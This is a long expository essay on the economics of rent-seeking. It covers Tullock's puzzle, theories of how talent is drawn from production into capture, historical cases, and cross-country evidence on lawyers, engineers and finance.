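Trading firms also mix productive work with rent-seeking. By standing ready to buy and sell at any time, they let investors trade when they want to. Some also detect large orders and buy just ahead of them, which takes money from whoever placed the order. A trader who learns some news a millisecond before everyone else can buy a share for $100 that is about to be worth $101, and the seller loses the dollar that the trader gains. The price would have moved a millisecond later anyway, so it is hard to see what society gets from paying for the faster connection. But speed can also help a firm offer better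 prices, and Glode and Ordoñez describe the overall effect of high-speed trading on markets as ambiguous.

A guard would have no work in a society without thieves, so Tullock's argument counts the guard's wages as a cost of theft. Where thieves exist, the guard may still be worth paying for. *Individual precautions to prevent theft* (1991) models an owner who minimises the expected amount stolen plus the cost of precautions. This calculation omits the effect on neighbours. If a visible guard sends the burglar next door, the owner benefits but society doesn't. Hidden protection can benefit neighbours, because thieves can't tell who has it. One example is Lojack, a concealed transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt estimated that each Lojack costs about $100 a year and prevents about $1,500 in thefts, mostly from other people's cars.

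An exam coach improves a pupil's chance of getting a scarce place. Suppose the coach's time is worth $2,000, the place is worth $20,000 to whoever gets it, and the pupil also learns some mathematics worth $500. The pupil's family gains a net $18,500. If an equally able rival would otherwise have taken the place, society is $1,500 worse off. Krueger describes a similar contest in which people get degrees to qualify for government jobs and then stay unemployed while they wait for one.

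Krueger observed that firms rarely specialise in rent-seeking. They do it as part of producing or distributing goods, and most people who do it don't think of themselves as rent-seekers. Sorting whole occupations into creators and capturers therefore misses most rent-seeking. Economists compare the private return on an extra hour of work, which is what the worker or employer gains, with the social return, which is the total gain to everybody. For the coach, the private return is far above the social return. For many inventors it is far below, because most people who use an idea never pay the inventor.

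### The objection that the word is only an insult

Some critics think economists call an activity rent-seeking when they dislike it. E. G. Pasour, in an article also called *Rent Seeking*, argues that observers can identify the waste only by substituting their own standard of value. If the state ought to run courts, for example, lobbying for better courts isn't necessarily wasteful. Samuels (2004), in *The Status of the Status Quo*, objects that the term favours existing law and those who benefit from it, because it treats any effort to change the law as unproductive; a loose enough definition would include campaigning against slavery.

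Critics of the term "rent-seeking" can cite many examples from the literature. Hillman and Long apply the term to migrants who move to countries with generous welfare systems, and suggest that it also fits men competing for women's attention.

Economists can, at least in principle, measure the gap between private and social returns. Krueger's measure needs few value judgements. It counts the people who could leave the import trade without reducing the goods and services available to the country. Anyone who would rather have more food with the same imports can accept that keeping these people in the trade is a loss. For a profession, researchers can ask whether other people's incomes fall when more people join it. Glode and Ordoñez cite a 2017 study by Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl that estimated these effects and found rent-seeking particularly prominent in finance and law.

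Such estimates still depend on what the researcher counts. In 1978, Cowling and Mueller estimated very high losses for the United States and Britain, partly because they treated advertising as rent-seeking, and the economist Stephen Littlechild disputed their approach. Market prices are also a poor measure of the value of a fairer law. The critics are right that calling a political cause rent-seeking doesn't show whether it is worthwhile, but their case against calling competition for import licences a waste is much weaker.

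### Tullock's puzzle

In 1972 Tullock pointed out that Americans apparently spent much less on seeking political favours than the value of those favours would suggest. Campaign spending was about $200 million, while the government's budget and regulations involved hundreds of billions. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found the same imbalance in 2000, when campaigns cost about $3 billion and the federal government spent $2 trillion.

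| Industry | Political contributions | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar | $192,000 in 1985 | More than $5 billion over five years |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million in 2000 | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies in 1999 |
| Defence | $13.2 million in 2000 | $134 billion in contracts in 2000 |

The defence comparison exaggerates the puzzle, because contractors must deliver weapons for the money and only their excess profit is a rent. Sugar is a stronger example, since the $5 billion was a transfer from consumers. Legal limits do not explain why contributions were small. Only 4% of contributions from political action committees, the funds through which companies and unions give to candidates, were at or near the $10,000 maximum. Two fifths of the 500 largest US companies had no such committee.

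Ansolabehere and colleagues think that most campaign donors aren't trying to buy anything. About 21 million people gave an average of $115 each in 2000, much as they might give to a charity. In elections for state governor from 1976 to 2000, campaign spending rose roughly in line with personal income. After adjusting for income, spending was no higher in states with larger budgets, as it should have been if donors were investing in the hope of a return.

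Contributions also seem to buy few votes. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies, and in about three out of four tests contributions had no significant effect or were associated with less support. In their own data on the House of Representatives, an extra $60,000 from companies changed a member's US Chamber of Commerce voting score by at most 2 points out of 100, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican changed it by more than 30. When they compared each member's votes over time, the effect of money disappeared. But nearly all this research covers recorded votes, and companies can also receive favours through a clause in a long bill or lenient regulation.

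Campaign contributions are only part of what interest groups spend to influence policy. In 1997 and 1998 they spent $3 billion on lobbying, ten times what their political action committees gave to candidates. Even the lobbying total is tiny compared with the federal budget.

Tullock argued that voters punish obvious gifts, so politicians have to hide them. A city that wants to reward bus drivers can't just hand them money, but it can run near-empty buses that need more drivers. If the extra routes cost $10 million and the drivers gain $3 million, they will compete only for the $3 million. Rent-seeking is then small, but the public still loses the other $7 million.

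Tullock also attributed low spending to free-riding, which Hillman and Ursprung work out with the contest formula. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people compete for a policy worth $100 to each member of the winning group. The policy is worth $100,000 to the whole group, but each member considers only their own $100 gain and hopes that the others will pay. The two groups together spend only $50. Groups that can make their members contribute will spend much more, so free-riding explains low spending by scattered consumers better than low spending by a handful of sugar producers.

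Hillman and Ursprung expect more rent-seeking in autocracies, where rulers can hand out favours openly and individuals compete for them directly. They support this with case studies. Governments have little reason to collect figures on their own favours, so researchers have relied on indirect clues such as the number of lawyers, expensive restaurants and golf courses in capital cities.

The US figures end a decade before the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which allowed companies and unions to spend unlimited amounts of their own money on election advertising. Even recent records of donations and lobbying fees would leave out Krueger's unneeded factories, Tullock's empty buses and the work that talented people would have done if capture had paid them less.

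## The argument that rent-seeking crowds out production

Lobbying budgets and campaign donations are small, but the main cost of rent-seeking may be the work that able people would otherwise have done. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, built a theory of growth on this idea, and Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, reached it independently from historical examples. The argument has five steps:

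1. Able people are scarce, and many of them could succeed in more than one occupation.
2. They choose the occupation that rewards ability best.
3. Laws and customs largely decide which occupation that is.
4. Some of the best-paid work captures wealth instead of creating it, so it pays the individual more than it gives society.
5. Capture stays profitable as more people take it up, so it can keep drawing people away from creation.

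If all five hold, capture uses up labour, acts as a tax on producers, and draws away people who would have improved technology. With a constant population, the loss of innovators matters most in the long run, because growth then depends on ideas.

### Whether able people can change occupation

People with a single great talent, such as singers, earn far more from using it than from any other work, so high pay in law or banking won't draw them away. Others have general intelligence and energy, and could be among the best in several occupations. Murphy and colleagues give the example of Antoine Lavoisier, a founder of modern chemistry whose main occupation was collecting taxes.

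But people who are good at creating wealth may not be good at capturing it. A patient experimenter, for example, could be a poor lobbyist. Baumol accepts that when rewards shift, the same people may not switch activities. Instead, some may drop out while others whose abilities suit the new rewards come forward. If those who take up rent-seeking would have been mediocre inventors anyway, society loses their ordinary work but few discoveries.

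The argument can survive this objection because it needs only a fair number of people who are good at both production and rent-seeking. *Reward structures and the allocation of talent* (Acemoglu, 1995) extends the theory in a footnote to people with different abilities, and the outcome then depends on those for whom the choice is close. The more people there are in this position, such as mathematicians who could work in either engineering or trading, the more easily rent-seeking can spread.

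### Why ability pays more in some occupations

Murphy and colleagues explain the choice of occupation with a simple formula for a firm's profit:

profit = s × A × F(H) − w × H

Here s is the technology available to everyone, A is the owner's ability, H is the amount of labour the firm hires, F describes how output rises with labour, and w is the wage. Suppose a firm sells $100,000 of goods and pays $60,000 in wages, which leaves the owner $40,000. An owner who is twice as able would sell $200,000 of goods with the same staff and keep $140,000, or 3.5 times as much, while an employee who is twice as able earns only twice as much. The more able owner would also hire more people, so the gap would widen further.

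The most able people therefore go where they can apply their ability on the largest scale. A surgeon can operate for only so many hours a day, but an inventor can put an idea into a product that millions of people buy. Capture can also be done on a large scale. In the model, each capturer's share of the total taken from producers depends on their ability and number of assistants, much as a player's chance of winning Tullock's raffle depends on how much they spend.

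If productive firms can grow more easily than rent-seeking ones, the most able people become entrepreneurs and the next most able become rent-seekers. Output is lower than it would be without rent-seeking, because rent-seeking employs people who could be producing, but growth is just as fast. If rent-seeking firms can grow more easily, they attract the most able people, and growth falls as well as output. For example, if the best entrepreneur in the whole population could improve technology by 3% a year, but the best of those who don't become rent-seekers could manage only 2%, growth falls to 2% and stays there.

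Two of the model's assumptions make this loss look larger and longer-lasting than it probably is. The first is that a single person, the most able entrepreneur, sets the growth rate of the whole economy. If growth depended on everybody's discoveries, losing the top few people to rent-seeking would matter roughly in proportion to what they would have discovered. The second is that ideas never get harder to find, so each generation improves on the last by the same percentage. The permanent fall in growth depends on this assumption, which is the case d = 0 in Jones's equation.

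Pay also depends on whether anyone can see who did the work. A lawyer who wins a case or a trader who makes a profit has a visible result, but an engineer in a team of two hundred does not and may be paid much the same as less able colleagues. Murphy and colleagues think this helps to explain why the car industry attracted great talent when it was new and less once it was mature. Only relative pay affects which occupation people choose, so a tax that takes the same share of exceptional earnings in every occupation gives nobody a reason to move.

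Slow growth may make rent-seeking more attractive. As people get richer, they often spend a growing share of their income on new kinds of goods, so fast growth makes innovation more profitable. When growth slows, the market for new products expands less, but people can still compete for existing wealth. Murphy and colleagues therefore expect more rent-seeking in rich, slow-growing countries. A rich country whose population has stopped growing fits that description, and its growth would slow further if talented people left innovation for rent-seeking.

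One objection is that people don't choose careers only for money, and many scientists could earn more elsewhere. Baumol's examples include prestige in the reward, which is more realistic but makes the theory harder to test, because prestige is harder to measure than pay.

### Rome, imperial China and medieval Europe

Baumol argues that every society has enterprising people, and that societies differ mainly in what they reward those people for doing. In ancient Rome, respectable men could grow rich from land, moneylending and public office, but trade and industry brought a loss of standing. The historian Moses Finley considers Cicero an honest governor, yet Cicero came home from governing Cilicia with 2.2 million sesterces, more than three times the annual income he thought would pay for a life of luxury. Freed slaves ran much of Rome's commerce, and those who did well bought land and copied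 the upper classes.

Baumol links these rewards to Rome's apparent failure to use its inventions. Engineers in Alexandria had a working steam engine but used it only to open and close a temple's doors. The Romans had the water mill by the first century BC, but Finley found little evidence that they used it much before the third century AD, or generally before the fifth.

Some historians blame slavery instead, since owners with plenty of slaves had little need for machines. Baumol replies that slaves were expensive to keep, so replacing them with water power would have freed them for more profitable work. But he concedes that the evidence of Roman stagnation is patchy, and that historians may have paid too little attention to improvements in farming. Later archaeology has weakened the example further. Researchers have found Roman water mills from well before the fifth century, including a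 complex of sixteen wheels at Barbegal in southern France, which they now date to the second century.

In imperial China, the surest way to wealth and honour was to pass the state examinations, which tested subjects such as Confucian philosophy and calligraphy. Under the Song dynasty, which ruled from 960 to the 1270s, the state held them every three years and only a few hundred people passed each time. Successful candidates became officials. Their salaries were low, so they recovered the cost of their long studies from the people they governed. Even rich merchants had low status, and they often spent their money preparing their sons for the examinations. The state could also seize private property, which discouraged people from investing in anything visible.

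However, the Song period was also one of the most inventive and prosperous in Chinese history. Baumol answers that inventions such as gunpowder and sophisticated water clocks did not lead to a flowering of industry. Even if that is true, the examinations didn't stop clever people from inventing things. The Chinese example is better evidence that rewards affect how widely a society uses its inventions than that they affect how many it makes.

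Medieval Europe is the most useful case because the rewards changed over time. In the early Middle Ages, a baron could gain most by seizing a neighbour's land and castles, and barons were highly innovative in things like armour and the design of castle towers. By the end of the eleventh century, towns were winning protection against arbitrary taxes and confiscation, and the Church and kings were restraining private wars. Water mills then spread across France and southern England, and people used them to grind grain, saw timber, make paper and work metal. By the early fourteenth century, 68 mills stood along less than a mile of the Seine in Paris. The Hundred Years' War then made fighting profitable again, and industry slowed.

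The timing fits Baumol's argument, but he acknowledges that plague, colder weather and the Church's hostility to new ideas may also explain the slowdown. Industry also could not have raised living standards much when about 90% of people worked in farming.

Historians also disagree about two of his later examples. Eric Hobsbawm held that the richest English families of the late seventeenth century owed their position to the Civil War, but other historians found that the war redistributed little property and that the elite relied on royal charters and monopolies. The other example is the French nobles, who in the older account lost their rank if they went into business, which would help explain why England industrialised first. Simon Schama found that French nobles were as deeply involved in finance and industry as British ones. Murphy and colleagues rely on the older view when they cite David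 Landes, who thought England and France used their talent differently.

Baumol's examples are convincing evidence that societies have rewarded very different activities. They are less convincing as evidence that these differences explain why some societies grew and others didn't, and Baumol does not claim that they prove the theory.

What people do for a living may also affect how it is rewarded. Acemoglu cites Henri Pirenne's account of Mediterranean trade, in which merchants lost social standing when trade shrank from the eighth century and regained it after trade revived in the twelfth. Historians have long disputed this account, and Acemoglu offers it only as an illustration. If Acemoglu is right, a government that wants to change what able people do cannot simply change the rewards, because the rewards partly depend on what people already do.

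### Whether capture always costs society more than it gives

Most occupations both create wealth and capture it from others, and Murphy and colleagues accept that even productive entrepreneurs take some of their profit from competitors. They argue only that people choose work for its private return, regardless of how much society gains from it.

The prospect of capturing value sometimes motivates people to create it. In the twelfth century, the owner of a water mill won a court ruling that banned animal- and hand-powered mills nearby. The ban was a form of rent-seeking, but Baumol suggests that the hope of such a monopoly, rather than the mill's efficiency, may have led people to build water mills. If so, preventing such bans would also have prevented some of the mills from being built.

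Bribes can also help people get round bad rules. Suppose a new factory would earn its owner $20,000 a month and the permit takes a year, but an official issues it immediately for a $50,000 bribe. The bribe is a transfer, and the country gets the factory's output a year earlier. The economist Nathaniel Leff made a similar defence of bribery in 1964, and in a 1983 model by Richard Ericson, bribes could make some people better off and nobody worse off when the government had badly distorted prices.

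The usual reply is that officials who profit from delays have a reason to create them. Murphy and colleagues note that limits on starting or expanding firms create opportunities for bribes. In India, people paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for government posts that controlled supposedly free irrigation water, because the posts let them charge farmers for it. The $50,000 bribe is useful if the year's delay already existed, but not if officials introduced the delay to collect bribes.

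Polterovich (2001) argues in *Rent Seeking, Tax Policy, and Economic Growth* that consumers can benefit when firms compete for tax money. In this model, tax revenue pays for public services, but part of it goes to the firms that spend the most capital on seeking subsidies. Growth always falls as a result, but if the government taxes too much, consumers may still prefer to get some of the money back. In the main example, the tax rate is 80% when the best rate would be 60%, and consumers are best off when firms compete for about 15% of the revenue.

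This example is a poor defence of rent-seeking. Its equations give growth of 9.4% a year without rent-seeking and 0.4% with it, so consumers could prefer the economy with rent-seeking only because they care so little about the future. The comparison is also uneven, because Polterovich starts both economies with the same productive capital but gives the one with rent-seeking another 1.5 units of rent-seeking capital for every productive unit. If both started with the same total capital, consumers in this model would be worse off with rent-seeking at any tax rate.

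### Whether capture chokes itself off

The dispute centres on the fifth step. Capturers take their income from producers, so as capturers multiply, they have fewer people to take from and more rivals to share with. On this view, the return to capture falls until the next person does better by producing, and capture stays small without anyone having to stop it.

But capture also lowers the reward for producing. If that reward falls faster than the reward for capture, people will keep moving into capture even though each capturer earns less than before. In *Why Is Rent-Seeking So Costly to Growth?*, Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) show this with a simple farming economy.

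Suppose a farmer who grows crops for market produces 10, and a capturer can take up to 6. Anyone can also grow food on a hidden plot, which yields 4 but is safe from capturers. Producers will switch to hidden plots if they are left with less than 4, so capturers cannot take more than 6 in total from each producer. The table shows what happens as capturers become more common among 100 people who either produce for market or capture.

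| Capturers per 100 people | Each producer keeps | Each capturer gets | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 (for the first one) | 10 |
| 25 | 8 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 50 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 60 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 70 | 4 | 2.6 | 3 |

With fewer than 40 capturers, producing pays better than capturing, so capturers go back to farming until none are left and everyone earns 10. Between 40 and 60 capturers, capturing pays better, so more people take it up. At 60, capturers get only 4 each, and nobody gains by switching activity. Above 60, some capturers stop capturing. The economy therefore has two stable outcomes, one where everybody earns 10 and one where everybody earns 4.

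The sceptics are right that capturers crowd one another out, but this happens only after income has fallen to the level that the hidden plots provide. They are also right about a country with few capturers, where capture dies out on its own in the same model. An economy gets trapped only if a shock, such as a war or the collapse of a government, pushes the number of capturers above 40 or temporarily makes capture easy enough to pay more than farming.

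Small reforms don't move an economy out of the bad outcome. If better policing cuts a capturer's maximum take from 6 to 5, the tipping point rises from 40 capturers to 50, but people there still earn 4. The bad outcome disappears only when a capturer can take less than 4, because people then earn more from hidden farming than from capture.

Higher productivity doesn't help an economy in the trap either. If each farmer learns to produce 20 and everything else stays the same, income in the good outcome rises to 20 and the tipping point rises to 70 capturers. But in the trap, the extra output only attracts more people to capture, until there are 80 capturers for every 20 producers and everyone still earns 4. If this example described real economies well, automation could double each producer's output without making anybody better off.

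Hidden plots reasonably represent farmers who can fall back on feeding their families. The equivalent in a rich country would be housework, cash jobs or leisure, and few people there are close to that floor. Rich countries also combine high incomes with a good deal of capture, which matches neither of the two stable outcomes. A model in which people differ in ability can easily produce a mixed outcome, because those who are best at capture stay in it even when most people do better by producing.

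Murphy and colleagues give three more reasons why capture may become more attractive as it spreads. Some of its costs are one-off, so once a country has laws that people can use to sue one another, each further lawsuit costs little. Attacks also create demand for defence, so people can sell the same skills for both. Finally, each thief is less likely to be caught when there are more thieves, because the police can catch only so many.

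### Extortion and the number of entrepreneurs

Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2003), in *Predator or prey?*, reach a less gloomy result with a model of organised extortion. Entrepreneurs choose between running a modern firm and running a gang. Each gang approaches one firm and demands a share of its sales, no larger than what the firm would have to spend to defend itself. When gangs outnumber firms, some arrive too late and get nothing, which lowers the average gang's income but doesn't necessarily end extortion.

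Whether a trap exists depends on how large a share of sales the gangs can take. For example, in an economy with 100 workers and 50 kinds of goods, a modern firm might make two units per worker after a fixed cost of half a worker, while a traditional workshop makes one. By the formulas of Mehlum and colleagues, this economy has no trap if gangs take less than 12.5% of sales, and always has one if they take more than 14.3%. Between those shares, a trap exists only if the country has too few entrepreneurs to create the demand for one another's goods that would make production the better choice.

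Higher productivity affects a trapped economy differently in the two models. In the farming economy, capturers collectively take everything above the level of the hidden plots, so they absorb any gain. In the extortion model, a gang can take only a fixed share, so better technology raises the profits of both firms and gangs and makes production more attractive. A firm therefore keeps part of any improvement if it can buy protection at a predictable price, but not if a new claimant appears whenever its profits rise.

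Mehlum and colleagues also find that countries with few new entrepreneurs each year never escape the trap. In the long run, the number of entrepreneurs equals the number who start each year divided by the share who leave each year. If 1,000 people a year start businesses and 5% of entrepreneurs leave each year, the country ends up with 20,000 entrepreneurs. A growing population helps because it brings in more entrepreneurs and enlarges the market. A country with a constant population has to rely on a higher rate of business creation, lower extortion or better technology.

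### Investment, careers and reform

Acemoglu adds investment to the argument. In this model, entrepreneurs invest before they know whether they will meet a capturer, somebody such as a corrupt customs officer who can demand part of the revenue. If 30% of people are capturers, an entrepreneur has a 30% chance of meeting one. If a capturer takes half the revenue, the entrepreneur keeps 85 cents of each dollar on average, and won't make an investment that brings in less than about $1.18 for each dollar spent. Investments that would bring in $1.10 don't happen, even though society would gain from them.

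As the share of capturers rises, entrepreneurs earn less and invest less. Capturers earn less too, because they meet fewer entrepreneurs, each of whom has less to take. The economy has several possible outcomes if producing pays better when nobody captures but capturing pays better at some higher share of capturers. If only the first condition holds, capture dies out. The second is quite demanding in Acemoglu's worked example, where it fails whenever a capturer gains less than half of a firm's revenue. The theory therefore doesn't show that every economy risks a trap, and the example gives no reason to expect one in a country where lawsuits and lobbying cost firms a few per cent of revenue.

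The model also explains why a trap could last for generations. Acemoglu assumes that people choose a career once, when they are young, based on how common capture already is. If it is common, entrepreneurs have poor prospects, so the next generation chooses capture too. The model's population is constant, with births equal to deaths, so even after a successful reform the share of capturers falls only as fast as they die. If 2.5% of people leave the workforce each year, the share takes about 28 years to halve. If the population grew 1% a year, larger cohorts of newcomers would shorten that to about 20 years. People do change careers, so the real times would be shorter, but the share would still fall more slowly in a constant population than in a growing one.

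Capturers may block the reform. Acemoglu imagines a vote on a larger police force that would catch corrupt officials. If more than half of the voters live off capture, the proposal fails. Existing capturers would gladly stop newcomers from competing with them, but it is hard to design a rule that hurts only newcomers. Governments sometimes compensate existing holders when they abolish a privilege, which makes reform easier to pass.

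Capture by officials may also hurt innovators more than other producers. Murphy and colleagues explained in 1993 that new firms need permits, licences and import quotas that established firms already have. Innovators also tend to have no lobby and little cash for bribes, and their projects take years to pay off, which gives officials time to raise their demands. Established firms can therefore keep producing as before while new ideas disappear. If so, an economy with a constant population loses its only lasting source of growth even though its current output hardly changes.

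### Growth alongside capture

Many economies have grown quickly despite extensive capture. China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades after 1978, while corruption was widespread. In the United States, output per person kept rising about 2% a year while law and finance expanded. Murphy and colleagues suggested in 1991 that the flow of talented people into these professions might be one reason for America's low productivity growth. Productivity growth sped up later in the 1990s, though talented people had not left either profession.

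China is the easier case to explain. Its reforms made private business far more rewarding, so production could grow relative to rent-seeking even though corrupt officials were also getting rich. China was also adopting technology that other countries had already invented, which takes skill and investment but few discoveries.

The American case fits the milder version of the 1991 theory, in which the most able people still become entrepreneurs, and capture lowers output without lowering growth. But this reply makes the theory almost impossible to refute, since one can always claim that growth would have been faster with fewer lawyers. Single-country examples cannot test the theory conclusively. Murphy and colleagues therefore compared many countries by their numbers of law and engineering students, but that test has problems too.

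### The loss when the population is constant

Jones's equation gives a rough idea of how much capture could reduce growth. Suppose the population is constant, knowledge initially grows 1% a year, and 20% of researchers move permanently into capture. Growth immediately falls to 0.8%. Growth after that depends on the difficulty exponent d. The figures below show how far knowledge falls short of the level it would otherwise have reached.

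| Years after the researchers leave | d = 0, λ = 1 | d = 3, λ = 1 | d = 2, λ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| 100 | 18% | 5% | 5% |
| 200 | 33% | 6% | 6% |
| In the very long run | Gap keeps growing | 7% | 8% |

If d is 0, growth stays at 0.8% permanently, and the loss eventually becomes very large. If d is 3, the growth rates with and without the diversion converge, because the slower economy has used up fewer of the easy discoveries. After a century, knowledge grows 0.24% a year with the diversion and 0.25% without it. The long-run loss is 1 − 0.8^(1/3), or about 7%. The last column, which uses Jones's other pair of estimates, gives almost the same result.

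A 7% loss is small compared with the differences between rich and poor countries, but large given how few workers moved. If researchers are 1% of the workforce, only 0.2% of workers have moved. If they had been ordinary workers, output would have fallen by roughly 0.2%. The loss is larger because everybody uses the ideas that researchers find.

The loss would be larger if the best researchers left. If the 20% who leave would have made half of all discoveries, knowledge would end up 14.5% lower after a century and 21% lower in the long run. Diverting 20% of the whole workforce would also be much worse. In Jones's model, where everyone both produces and discovers, output would immediately drop by a fifth and end up about 26% lower.

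Other assumptions make the loss smaller. Ideas cross borders, so if a country does a quarter of the world's research and a fifth of its researchers leave research, the world loses only 5% of its research effort, and knowledge ends up about 1.7% lower. If λ is close to zero, extra researchers add little, so diverting them does little harm. And if firms already have more ideas than they can use, as Fort and colleagues' findings suggest, losing people who can turn ideas into products would matter more than losing researchers.

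In the long run, a growing population would also lose 7%, but it would make up the loss sooner. With d = 3, λ = 1 and population growth of 1% a year, the delay eventually settles at about 22 years. With a constant population, the delay keeps growing. Four fifths of the researchers need 125 years to discover what all of them would have discovered in 100, and 250 years to discover what would have taken 200.

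## Evidence on rent-seeking across whole economies

The 7% loss in the last calculation assumes that a fifth of researchers leave for capture. Nobody knows the true share, because nobody can count the people who would be inventing things if capture paid less. Economists have instead looked for indirect signs by comparing students' choices, pay in finance and estimates of each profession's effect on everyone else, and most of what they have found is correlation.

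### Engineers and lawyers

Murphy and colleagues tested their theory of talent by treating engineering students as future creators and law students as future capturers. Across 91 countries, they compared the share of college students in each field in 1970 with growth in GDP per person from 1970 to 1985. They also analyzed the 55 countries with more than 10,000 students separately, because small countries send many students abroad and tend to have worse data.

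The table shows how much faster or slower countries grew, in percentage points a year, if their share of students in a field was 10 percentage points higher. Standard errors are in brackets. Ten points is a big difference, since the average country had about 10% of its students in engineering and 9% in law.

| Sample and controls | Engineering | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 91 countries, income in 1960 only | +0.54 (0.27) | −0.31 (0.25) |
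| 55 countries, income in 1960 only | +1.25 (0.37) | −0.65 (0.49) |
| 91 countries, all controls | −0.10 (0.23) | −0.24 (0.20) |
| 55 countries, all controls | +0.54 (0.34) | −0.78 (0.40) |

The full set of controls adds investment, primary schooling, government consumption, and revolutions and coups. Murphy and colleagues concluded that "Lawyers are indeed bad, and engineers good, for growth." The estimate for law is negative in all four rows, but only the last is about twice its standard error. The engineering result is clear without the additional controls, but disappears in the larger sample when they are included.

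The controls matter so much for engineering because countries with many engineering students also did other things that help growth. Where the share of students in engineering was ten points higher, private investment was higher by about 2.4% of GDP and more children were in primary school. Murphy and colleagues accept that some countries may "just do things right". But good entrepreneurs make investment more attractive, so controlling for investment could hide part of a real effect. Law enrolment had no clear link with any of the controls, so the controls don't explain its weak negative effect or hide a larger one.

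Growth after 1970 cannot have caused enrolments in 1970, which rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation. But a country that was industrialising in the 1960s needed engineers then, and whatever was driving its industrialisation probably kept it growing afterwards.

Law students are also a poor measure of capture. Lawyers enforce contracts as well as fight over wealth, and in many countries a law degree is the ordinary route into the civil service. The theory is about the most able students, and enrolment shares don't show which students those were. An earlier study by Magee, Brock and Young counted lawyers instead of students in 35 countries. It also found slower growth where there were more lawyers, but it has most of the same problems. The 1991 regressions are therefore correlations that fit the theory, but they only weakly support the half about lawyers.

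### Institutions and fields of study

Later researchers studied why students choose law. If courts are weak and officials corrupt, capture pays better, and more students should prepare for it. In *Institutions and Allocation of Talent*, Natkhov and Polishchuk compared 95 countries, using data on graduates mostly from 2005 to 2009 and a World Bank index of the rule of law averaged over 2000 to 2005. In the half of the countries with the weaker rule of law, 8.3% of graduates had studied law and 6.8% science, compared with 4.2% and 9.7% in the other half.

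The pattern survives controls for income, oil, population and other factors. When the rule of law is one standard deviation stronger, the share of law graduates is about 2.3 percentage points lower. To better isolate the causal effect, Natkhov and Polishchuk used a country's legal tradition as an instrument, on the assumption that it affects students' choices only through institutions. Countries that inherited English common law tend to protect property better. With this instrument, the estimated effect of institutions on students' choices was almost three times as large.

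Legal tradition is a doubtful instrument here because it also affects how many lawyers a country needs and how universities train them. Law is a postgraduate degree in the United States but a popular first degree in much of Europe and Latin America, which could partly explain why law makes up 3.0% of graduates in common-law countries and 7.2% in the others. Natkhov and Polishchuk reply that common-law trials use more lawyers, so any bias should run the other way. Their reply addresses the demand for lawyers but not the way universities teach them.

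The collapse of communism comes closest to a natural experiment. Under Soviet influence, universities across the region taught a great deal of engineering and science and had few law schools. After 1990 the countries' institutions diverged, and so did their students' choice of subjects. Interest in law rose sharply in both Poland and Ukraine in the early 1990s. It later subsided in Poland, where the share of science graduates recovered, but not in Ukraine. Sixteen Polish universities award law degrees, compared with hundreds of institutions in Ukraine. Across 20 former communist countries, the link between the rule of law and the gap between law and science graduates is about 65% stronger than in the whole sample.

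However, these countries' institutions were not randomly assigned. For example, Poland was preparing to join the European Union, which could have changed its courts and its universities at the same time. The regression also has seven explanatory variables for only 20 countries. A stronger test would need a change in the reward for capture that reached some places before others, such as an anti-corruption drive that began in different provinces in different years. None of the studies described here uses such a change.

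The theory also predicts that the most able people respond most strongly to bad institutions. Among 17 countries with a weak rule of law, those whose schoolchildren did better in international tests had 7.3% of graduates in law, against 2.9% in the rest. Where the rule of law was strong, the difference was small. However, Kenya and Tanzania are at the low end and Russia and Armenia at the high end, so the gap may reflect differences between former British colonies and former Soviet republics rather than the response of able people.

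Natkhov and Polishchuk repeated the growth test for 2000 to 2009. Across 94 countries, growth was slower where more graduates had studied law and faster where more had studied science, as expected, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. Among the 20 former communist countries, a larger share of law graduates was associated with much slower growth, and the estimate was more than four times its standard error. The share of science graduates had no visible effect in these countries either. Most of the graduate data come from the second half of the decade, so slow growth might have pushed students towards law. The broad finding of 1991 has not held up well in newer data, though the link between institutions and what students choose to study is fairly strong.

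### Finance

Critics mention finance more often than any other profession. Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef traced pay in the US finance industry over a century. According to their figures, used in *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent* (Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl, 2015), workers on the investment side of the industry earned 9% more than other non-farm workers in 1980 and 3.6 times as much in 2005. Their share of all workers rose from 0.35% to 0.87%. The shift towards finance was larger for elite graduates. Among men who left Harvard around 1970, academia was far more common than finance, but among those who left twenty years later, finance was 50% more common than academia.

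Higher pay clearly coincided with more people working in finance, but this does not show whether growth suffered. In *Why does financial sector growth crowd out real economic growth?*, Cecchetti and Kharroubi (2015) studied 20 countries over 30 years and found that productivity grew more slowly when the financial sector grew faster. According to a summary in VoxEU, an economics website, credit booms did the most harm to industries that spend heavily on research.

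This is a correlation, and the movement of talent into finance need not be the reason for it. One version of the paper by Cecchetti and Kharroubi contains a model in which skilled people go into finance at the expense of other industries. The November 2015 version instead explains the pattern by the projects banks prefer to fund. Buildings, for example, make better collateral than research, so easier lending favours projects that raise productivity less. The journal version, *Why Does Credit Growth Crowd Out Real Economic Growth?* (Cecchetti and Kharroubi, 2019), measures the growth of credit instead of the financial sector, and in it entrepreneurs choose safer projects with lower returns. If one of these later explanations is right, finance slows growth by directing money badly, and moving skilled people from banking to engineering would do little about it.

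D'Acunto and Frésard (2018), in *Finance, Talent Allocation, and Growth*, tested the talent explanation directly with data on 13 sectors in 24 countries from 1970 to 2005. They argue that high pay in finance is a problem only if it exceeds what finance contributes. So they measured how much faster the relative pay of skilled finance workers grew than their relative value added. Value added is the value of what they produce minus the cost of purchases from other sectors. If relative pay rises 30% and relative value added 10%, the difference is 20 percentage points.

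When the gap widened, skilled workers left other sectors, especially innovative ones, but in small numbers. A typical increase in the gap over five years went with a fall of half a percentage point in the share of workers outside finance who were skilled, from an average of 16%. That is about 3% of the skilled workers in those sectors. D'Acunto and Frésard found no link between the gap and later growth, patents, scientific articles or the number of students in science and engineering.

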